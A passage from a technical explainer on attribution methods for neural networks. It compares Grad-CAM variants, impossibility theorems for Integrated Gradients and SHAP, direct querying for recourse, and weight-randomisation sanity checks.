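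Next, Draelos and Carin showed people 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, without saying which method had made which map, and asked three questions about each pair. Five of the 42 workers answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM area to be bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM area in 14%.

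So people would probably prefer the map that misrepresents the network's computation. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful map would highlight the tracks, and a viewer would rate it lower for not highlighting the train.

Measuring overlap with the object is a weak test for the same reason. Draelos and Carin turned each map into a region, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. They then divided the area the region shared with the labelled object by the total area the two covered. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, with 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet variant. They suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas beyond those the network used and so happens to cover more of the object, and they rightly do not count this in its favour.

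Draelos and Carin also propose using a guaranteed map's overlap with the object to judge the network instead of the method. They take low overlap as a sign that the network relies on the background. But overlap is also low if the network relies on one small part of the object, such as a dog's head, and they note that classifiers tend to do this.

Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples of two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the chest wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was relying on the right part of the scan. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

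### Several final layers, and earlier ones

If a network has two or more fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, the logit is no longer a weighted sum of the feature maps, and the proof fails. The failure can be serious even in a tiny network. Let a be the only value in the last feature map, and let the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(2 − a)

At a = 3, the logit is 1 and the gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give this position a score of 3. Setting a to 0 would raise the logit to 2, so the position lowered the logit by 1 compared with an empty feature map, even though its positive score suggests an increase.

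In any network, HiResCAM gives a position a score of 0 if the logit doesn't respond to small changes there, because the gradient at that position is 0. Grad-CAM can give such a position a nonzero score, because it weights every position in a feature map by the same average gradient.

Moving to an earlier layer causes the same difficulty as adding final layers, because more of the network's nonlinear operations then follow the chosen feature maps. At the input, HiResCAM becomes gradient times input, with all the problems of saturation. Grad-CAM does worse there, because the only feature maps are the image's colour channels and each gets a single weight, so it can only produce a reweighted version of the picture.

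Experiments support this. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for VGG and AlexNet located objects less and less well when computed at earlier layers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested which pixels in an image keep their importance under small disturbances, using ResNet-18. At the input layer, removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels lowered the network's confidence less than removing those of any other method compared, and Grad-CAM located the right object at a rate close to chance. At the final layer, removing the first batch of pixels changed the prediction for most methods.

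### The axioms behind XGrad-CAM

Grad-CAM's designers did not derive the averaging from a principle. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, tried to supply one. They keep a single weight for each feature map and ask which weights come closest to satisfying two axioms:

- Sensitivity: the scores that come from one feature map add up to the fall in the logit when someone sets that whole map to 0.
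- Conservation: all the scores together add up to the logit.

The first is stricter than the sensitivity axiom for Integrated Gradients, which requires only a nonzero score. Conservation is close to completeness, with empty feature maps as the baseline.

To find the weights, Fu and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinear operations are ReLUs, the logit equals the sum of gradient times value over any layer, plus a term ε from the biases of later layers. For example, if the logit is ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(2 − a), then at a = 3 gradient times value is 3, the biases contribute −2, and the logit is 1.

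If we ignore ε and a second term, which measures how much removing one feature map changes the effect of the others, both axioms lead to the same weight:

βₖ = Σₚ [Aₖ(p) / Σ_q Aₖ(q)] × ∂y/∂Aₖ(p)

This is an average of the gradient, with each position weighted by its value in the feature map. Fu and colleagues call the resulting method XGrad-CAM. On 1,000 images, they found that the two ignored terms were small on average in the last convolutional layers of five well-known networks. The terms were large in early layers, so the derivation doesn't support using XGrad-CAM there.

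Changing the feature map in the earlier example to (4, 2) shows what the new weight corrects. The final weights are still 3 and −1, so the logit is 12 − 2 = 10.

| Method | Multiplier | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 3 and −1 | 12 and −2 | 10 |
| XGrad-CAM | 10/6 | 6.67 and 3.33 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 and 2 | 6 |

XGrad-CAM satisfies both axioms exactly here, while Grad-CAM's total is 4 too low. But XGrad-CAM gives the second position a positive score even though that position lowered the logit. Both axioms constrain only the totals over whole feature maps, not how a total is divided among positions, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful in the location sense.

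Fu and colleagues then measured how far each method departs from the axioms on ImageNet photographs, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They also masked the 20% of each image with the highest scores in its map and recorded the relative fall in the network's confidence.

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.469 |
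| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.491 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 0.484 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.494 |

Ablation-CAM removes each feature map in turn and sets its weight from the fall in the logit, so its sensitivity error is 0 by construction, but it took about 35 times as long as XGrad-CAM. Grad-CAM++, which builds its weights from higher-order derivatives, broke both axioms badly yet produced the largest fall in confidence, so satisfying the axioms is a poor guide to how a method will do in masking tests. Fu and colleagues prefer XGrad-CAM to Grad-CAM++ because people could more often tell which class its maps were meant to explain. Five people who looked at maps for photographs with two objects named the correct class about 70% of the time with XGrad-CAM, 31% with Grad-CAM++ and about 71% with Grad-CAM.

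For networks with the CAM architecture, the new weights make no difference. The gradient is the same at every position, so any average of it gives the same weight. Fu and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM are equivalent for these networks.

Later writers have sometimes credited XGrad-CAM with properties it lacks. Fu and colleagues say that CAM methods break implementation invariance because their maps depend on the choice of layer, but the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) lists this property among XGrad-CAM's axioms.

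### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from a cooperative game. A cooperative game assigns a value to every group of players, and the Shapley value divides the total among the players, as the Shapley-Shubik method does among inputs. Computing the Shapley value exactly for a network would take far too long, so Cai approximates the game's value function with a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the function's curvature as well as its slope. Cai calls the resulting method ShapleyCAM.

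How much the curvature can add depends on the output being explained. In a ReLU network, the logit is piecewise linear in the feature maps, so its second derivatives with respect to them are 0 wherever they exist, and a second-order expansion reduces to a first-order one. A probability has curvature because of the softmax. Cai argues that logits and probabilities both have limitations as the output to explain, and proposes a third function instead.

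Other researchers change the network to make its maps easier to interpret. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a convolutional network that reserves R of its last feature maps for each class. The paper proves that the Grad-CAM map for a class is then the average of that class's R feature maps, so the weight αₖ is 1/R for those maps and 0 for all others. One forward pass produces the maps for every class without computing gradients. The proof relies on how this network is built, so it does not apply to a classifier that already exists.

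New variants of Grad-CAM keep appearing. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) lets the gradient weights vary by position, an approach Draelos and Carin advocated six years earlier.

### Maps that highlight what the network cannot use

Draelos and Carin claim that the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of network is to prove it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested faithfulness about location by experiment. They built a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture, so any highlighting there must be wrong.

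Taimeskhanov and colleagues began with a VGG-16 network and removed its last pooling step, so that the first fully connected layer receives feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. They set all of that layer's weights for the bottom 9 rows to 0 and kept them at 0 throughout training. Only the top 5 rows could then affect the output. Those rows still depend on pixels well below them, because each convolution mixes neighbouring positions. Tracing the connections back to the image, they found that the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels could not influence the output. They call this strip, 24% of the image, the dead zone.

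The network's first answer was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. The network probably still worked with the block because the main object in these photographs is usually near the centre.

For the test, they made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead zone. They made each picture in the first set by joining two photographs, and used an image generator for the second set. For each map, they computed the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map.

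| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method that uses one weight per feature map highlighted part of the dead zone. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49 on this measure, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that the dead zone holds about 5% of the map's total squared value, not 22.7%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 13.4 across pictures, so some maps must have been much worse than the average. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use gradients, did no better than a uniform map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* found that Eigen-CAM's maps hardly change even when the network can no longer classify anything.

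XGrad-CAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, even though it was designed to satisfy axioms. HiResCAM scored 0 because it multiplies by the gradient at each position, and the gradient is 0 at the blocked positions. It scored 0 even though the proof by Draelos and Carin does not cover this network, which ends in three fully connected layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also have a theorem about Grad-CAM in a simpler network with random weights, before any training. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one fully connected layer in which the weights for the lower half are 0. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position, including positions in the blocked half, is at least

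((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖

Here h by w is the size of the feature maps, h′ by w′ is their size after pooling, and τ is the standard deviation of the random weights. ‖m‖ is the length of the image patch the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive unless the patch is entirely black. With many filters, the bound grows roughly with the square root of V.

The theorem is weaker than it first sounds, since the positive expected score comes from Grad-CAM's last step, which replaces negative sums with 0. With random weights, the sum at a blocked position is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average would be 0 without that step. The theorem still establishes that Grad-CAM gives scores to positions the network cannot use, and the experiment shows that training doesn't remove the problem.

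### Positions in a feature map are not pixels

HiResCAM correctly gave the whole dead zone a score of 0, but it also gave 0 to the 82 rows of pixels just above it, which can influence the output. Its map was blank in the lowest 136 rows, or 61% of the image, while the dead zone covers only 24%.

Enlarging the map causes this. Each of the 14 rows in the feature maps corresponds to 16 rows of pixels, so enlarging the map places the top 5 rows over the top 80 rows of pixels, plus a few more from smoothing. But the values in those 5 rows depend on pixels as far down as row 170, so the cause of a highlight may be up to about 90 rows away from the highlighted pixels. The same can happen in a network with the CAM architecture, because the proofs go back only as far as the last feature maps and don't show which pixels gave a position its value.

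The highlighting still usually lands near the right place, because the pixels that most influence a position tend to be close to the centre of the area it draws on. Draelos and Carin call the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, which is a reasonable assumption for a photograph of a dog but isn't part of the theorem.

Coarse maps are a separate limitation. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's later layers to get feature maps of 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, because the finer maps located objects better. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) leaves the network unchanged and sharpens the last layer's map step by step, multiplying it by maps from earlier layers. The result has the input's resolution, but the proof for the last layer no longer applies to it.

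*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows that a map of positions may tell us little about pixels. It ran a deletion test, in which a lower score is better, on networks that detect defects.

| Network and method | Result | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

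ViT-Tiny is a small transformer, and attention rollout is a method that follows its attention weights from layer to layer. The Grad-CAM maps looked smooth and plausible, but deleting pixels in the order the maps ranked them did about as well as deleting them at random. The ResNet and DenseNet families have the CAM architecture, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer correctly gives what each position added to the logit. Such a map can still fail the deletion test, because setting pixels to 0 changes the values at many positions at once and produces images unlike the network's training images.

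## What may be concluded from the scores

A positive score from Integrated Gradients doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, though an analyst will probably read it that way. Nor does a score of 0 imply that changing the feature would leave the output the same. This is true even if the integral is exact and the baseline is sensible.

### Four functions with two scores between them

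Integrated Gradients can give a feature the same score in two models even when a small increase in that feature would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Suppose models f and g each have a single feature z, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Let f(z) = z. Let g rise in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 2 at z = 0.5, then fall in a straight line to 1 at z = 1 and keep falling at the same rate. The slope of g is 4 over the first half of the path from baseline to input and −2 over the second half, so its average is 1, the same as for f. Integrated Gradients therefore gives z a score of 1 in both models.

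Now suppose h rises from 0 to 1 at z = 0.5, falls back to 0 at z = 1, and again keeps falling beyond that. We can compare it with a function that always returns 0.

| Function | Score of z | Slope at the input | Change in output if z rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| g | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| h | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising z increases the output of f but not of g. The function h shows that a feature that differs from its baseline value can score 0 and still matter.

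Integrating along another path would not help, because with one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Every complete method therefore gives these same four scores for this baseline.

### The analyst's question as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, proves that the difficulty is general. The proof treats the analyst's task as a hypothesis test. The analyst sees the scores but not the model, and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that raising it lowers the output. The rule for choosing may involve chance.

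The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it returns "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it returns "lowers" when that is true. Each is the lowest such probability among all the models that fit the hypothesis, because the analyst doesn't know which model produced the scores.

An analyst who ignores the scores and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, and to 2 for a perfect rule. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a sum above 1 if the scores come from a complete and linear method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

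Both f and g produce a score of 1, so any rule must answer "raises" with the same probability p for both. The rule is then right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem rests on two assumptions, one about the baseline and one about the models.

The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If we move the baseline for g from 0 to 0.9, the output falls from 1.2 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the score is −0.2. For f the score becomes 0.1. Both signs are now right, because by completeness each score equals the exact effect of moving z from 0.9 to 1, which is the kind of change the analyst was asking about. With the baseline at 0, most of the score comes from behaviour far from the input.

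The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with compensating behaviour elsewhere. Given any two hypotheses about behaviour near the input, and a model that fits each, we can then change the models only further away until their scores are equal. As with f and g, the analyst cannot use the scores to tell which hypothesis is true. ReLU networks easily meet this condition because they can join straight pieces of any slope.

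With several features, we can build each of the two models as a sum of one function per feature. For example, the models could be f(x₁) + x₂ and g(x₁) + x₂, evaluated at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity and dummy, so it scores each function separately and gives both features a score of 1 in both models, although raising x₁ has opposite effects on their outputs.

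The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because its scores are not complete in general. This is not a reason to prefer it, since an incomplete method can also fail to answer the question.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a decision. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. If the lender's model behaves like g near the applicant's income, an applicant who relies on a positive score for income would change it in the wrong direction.

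The other task is to find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark in a photograph, that should have nothing to do with the answer. The two hypotheses are that changing the feature changes the output and that it doesn't. The feature scores 0 for both functions in the last two rows of the table, although only one of them depends on it. An auditor who cleared a model because the watermark scored 0 would be making the inference that the theorem rules out.

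The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't restrict it. The gradient is 1 for f and −2 for g, which distinguishes them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that the gradient can succeed on such questions in cases where Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing. But the gradient only describes small changes. Lowering z from 1 to 0.2 reduces the output of g from 1 to 0.8, whereas extrapolating from the slope of −2 at z = 1 would give a rise of 1.6.

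### Trained networks

A theorem about worst cases doesn't show whether trained networks behave like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset so that the results would not depend on a single training run. Plain gradients did better than the complete and linear methods in some tests, but in others every method failed. An analyst therefore can't solve the problem by always using the gradient instead of Integrated Gradients. Which method works depends on the task and on how large a change the analyst has in mind.

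*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a similar split between size and direction in a steering experiment. A linear probe uses internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review is positive. The experimenters measured the effect of steering a feature as the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They tested Integrated Gradients and also the probe's weights, which are its plain gradient.

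| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (identical to SHAP here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only 0.256 and 0.410 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The weights were better for direction and Integrated Gradients was better for size. Because the probe is linear, the Integrated Gradients scores describe it exactly, even where the correlation is low. The experimenters measured the effects in GPT-2 itself, which may use the features differently, and that difference could explain a low correlation.

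They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. The scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input then correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none reliably predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful in the change sense, since they use much of the same arithmetic and can easily be wrong in the same way.

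In a further test, the experimenters edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. (AUROC is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520. A feature that is no longer active is probably close to its baseline value, so this looks like another case of baseline blindness.

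### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that scores come with no guarantee for a rich class of models, but they may still be right for a particular network, or even for most networks. Training may rarely produce functions that bend like g between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a score can be wrong at least a quarter of the time, but an analyst has to measure how often this happens in a given classifier.

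The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's score by the feature's value minus its baseline value gives that slope exactly. Without the division, the score can have the opposite sign from the slope. For F(x) = −x with baseline 0 and input −1, the score is 1, but raising x lowers the output. A positive score therefore means that raising the feature raises the output only if the feature is above its baseline value.

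A nonzero score from a linear model also does not show that the feature is statistically associated with the thing the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns about suppressor variables, which have no such association but help the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus unrelated noise, and x₂ is a separate measurement of the same noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2.

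The −2 is correct about the model, since removing x₂ would raise the output by 2. But it doesn't mean that high values of x₂ are typical of inputs without the signal, because x₂ has the same average with or without the signal. SHAP, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation also give suppressors nonzero scores. An attribution describes how the model uses a feature, and analysts need other evidence to draw conclusions about the world.

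### The nearest thing to a reply

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the theorem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) come closest in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Their negative result is broader, but they attribute it to the setting instead of the methods. They conjecture that only simple models can have useful explanations for every input, and prove one version of this for tabular data.

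Their test of an explanation compares two sets of models. The first contains every model that the user considers possible and that gives the observed output for the input being explained. The second contains only the models from the first set that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is more restricted in what it can predict on a random sample of other inputs. If the second set can still produce every combination of predictions that the first could, the user has learned nothing about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

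A gradient passes this test if the user knows that the model is linear, because one output and one gradient determine a linear model. But a tiny amount of roughness in the model can make it fail. The function z + 0.001 × sin(10,000z) never differs from z by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11, so we can learn almost nothing about its overall trend from its gradient at a single point.

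Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the size of the gradient is bounded. The slope could still reverse immediately after the input. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change. For example, if the slope at the input is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit, then raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11.

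This qualifies the good results for plain gradients. The gradient is always accurate for a small enough change, but the user doesn't know how small the change must be. A ReLU network has no overall limit on how fast its gradient changes, because the gradient jumps at every crease. For such a network, an analyst would need evidence that the gradient is stable around the particular input, and Günther and colleagues show that this is also sufficient.

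SHAP follows the same pattern. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth and uninformative when their depth is unlimited. The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy any finite number of them by changing its behaviour in tiny regions. The user still can't exclude anything about its predictions on a new sample.

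Günther and colleagues list Integrated Gradients among the variants of the gradient and say that many of their negative results also apply to explanations derived from the raw gradient. But their theorem is about a single gradient, so it doesn't directly cover Integrated Gradients, which depends on gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

Günther and colleagues also set a severe standard, since they consider only what a user can exclude with certainty. Most users would settle for a conclusion that is probably right, and an engineer may have good reason to think that a trained model's output doesn't oscillate 10,000 times per unit. They leave such conclusions to future work. They also say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploring data, where a wrong hint does little harm. The Grad-CAM maps of the classifier that distinguished doctors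 from nurses were useful in this way.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, running the model on altered inputs, which can usually answer a question that the analyst can state precisely. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether raising z would raise the output can raise z and compare the two outputs. One extra evaluation of each function is enough to distinguish f from g at z = 1.1.

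Most questions cover a range of changes, so the analyst samples many altered inputs from that range and looks at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach too, and give an example that takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. An evaluation needs no backward pass, but 20,000 of them still take far more computation than the 50 gradient steps that Captum uses by default. The results also apply only to the question that the analyst asked.

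The number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Trying ten values for each of three features takes 1,000 evaluations, and six features take a million. An image or an executable has too many parts for an exhaustive search, so direct querying works best after someone has narrowed the question to a few parts. Attribution scores are a reasonable way to choose those parts, as long as the final claim is based on the results of the queries.

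In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) turned direct querying into a method for people refused credit. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the proportion of allowed changes to that feature that lead to the desired decision. If changing one feature necessarily changes another, as when a longer account history means a higher age, the calculation includes both changes.

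One of their examples is a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor, whom the model refuses.

| Change | Decisions after the change | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce loans to 2, 1 or 0 | Accept, refuse, accept | 2/3 |
| Add a guarantor | Accept | 1 |
| Change age | Not possible | 0 |

The row for loans shows why a single direction can mislead. Repaying one loan helps, repaying two doesn't, and repaying all three helps again. A responsiveness score of 2/3 doesn't show which changes work either, but the evaluations used to compute it do.

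Cheon and colleagues argue that lenders should not base their letters to rejected applicants on SHAP scores, partly because of the impossibility theorem and partly because SHAP ignores which features a person can change. In one case from a credit dataset, some of the four features with the highest SHAP scores, such as age, could not change, and no allowed change to the others, such as credit utilisation, would have reversed the decision. Direct querying found two features whose change could have reversed it, monthly income and having multiple credit lines.

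These scores cover changes to one feature at a time. If every score is 0, either nothing the applicant can do will alter the decision or the applicant must change several features together, and the scores don't distinguish between these cases. Sampling can also miss changes that would alter the decision if they are rare. If one allowed change in ten would alter it, 20 random trials will miss all such changes about 12% of the time, while 100 trials almost never will. If only one in a thousand would, it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of finding one.

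### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A different impossibility theorem appeared in May 2026. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. All three words have special meanings here:

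- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher. This takes the attributions for granted, so it is none of the three senses of faithfulness used so far.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a change in output.

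Suppose two features always have the same value in the training data. One training run may produce the model 2x₁ and another the model 2x₂. The models make identical predictions whenever the two features are equal, but at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the scores are 2 and 0 for one model and 0 and 2 for the other. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and if it is also stable, it must put the same feature first for both models. It therefore contradicts the scores of one of them.

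The proof assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some models rank them one way and some the other. The conclusion then follows almost at once from the definitions, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that symmetric training procedures make the assumption hard to avoid, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They calculate that two training runs will rank two interchangeable features in opposite orders half the time, and the measured rate on a breast cancer dataset was 48%.

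Their predictions of how uneven the scores become are less reliable. For gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, a simplified formula predicts that the favoured feature in a group with correlation 0.9 will get 5.26 times the credit of the others. In their simulations, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3.

Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, because Integrated Gradients has both. The theorem is about what methods with both properties fail to reveal.

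Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the scores of one fixed model reveal how that model behaves, while Caraker and colleagues ask whether one ranking can describe all the models that the same data and training procedure might have produced. An auditor who has to explain why a deployed classifier flagged a particular input is concerned only with that classifier, so it doesn't matter that a retrained copy might have relied on a correlated feature. That possibility matters a great deal to someone who wants to claim that a feature is important for the task in general.

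For that second purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging the absolute SHAP values for each feature, and reporting a tie where the models disagree. They report that averaging over at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. In the example with 2x₁ and 2x₂, the average is 1 for each feature. That is a fair summary of what the data support, but it would be the wrong explanation for either model's decisions, because neither model gives its two inputs equal weight.

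## Testing the scores on the trained model

The impossibility theorem does not establish how often scores mislead in a given classifier, so users have to find out by experiment. The quickest experiments check whether the scores depend on what the network learned. Slower ones alter input features in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. Some researchers instead build networks whose correct attributions they know in advance, which tests the method but not its result on the user's own network.

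### Randomising the weights

Many heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, warned that such an outline can pass for an explanation although it has nothing to do with the network. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap of attribution scores.) They proposed a test that an edge detector would fail:

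1. Compute the map for an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Work back towards the input in the same way until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first.

A method fails if its maps barely change, because such maps can't reflect what the network learned. In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a copy of the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the real labels.

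Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, which probably explains why both failed.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. On Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because each score is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. With a black baseline and random slopes, the map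 is a noisy copy of the picture.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear on another measure Adebayo and colleagues used, SSIM, which scores the similarity of two images patch by patch. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Later disputes over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of Integrated Gradients, had already answered an earlier paper by the same group. Their reply, *A Note about*, used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, all those pixels score 0 in any network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero in both.

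When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomized. Multiplying one picture by two unrelated random lists gives two results with a correlation of 0.42, so the picture alone could account for what remained. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. They conclude that Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, but say this doesn't make it trustworthy. A user who runs the test should therefore keep the signs and leave out any part of the input that equals the baseline.

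The result can also depend on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, and a correct map for the trained network may do the same. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. For one task, they paired photographs of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed list that included espresso. The maps for untrained networks covered both objects, and in the examples shown the maps for the trained network covered only the espresso. This was true of plain gradients and of guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM.

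Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more damaging objection, that pure noise does very well. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 makes the factor 0.50, while a covariance of 0 makes it 0.005. A method that returned fresh random scores every time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights.

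Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on the lake, so the lake should score about 0 before and after. In ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry values past each layer, the logits after randomising one layer still correlated clearly with the original logits.

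To fix problems with the randomisation test, Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose either averaging over several samples to reduce noise, or randomising every weight and measuring how much more complex the map becomes. The second approach avoids similarity measures, which can disagree. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations that produce the maps, and reports that this can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when the maps look alike.

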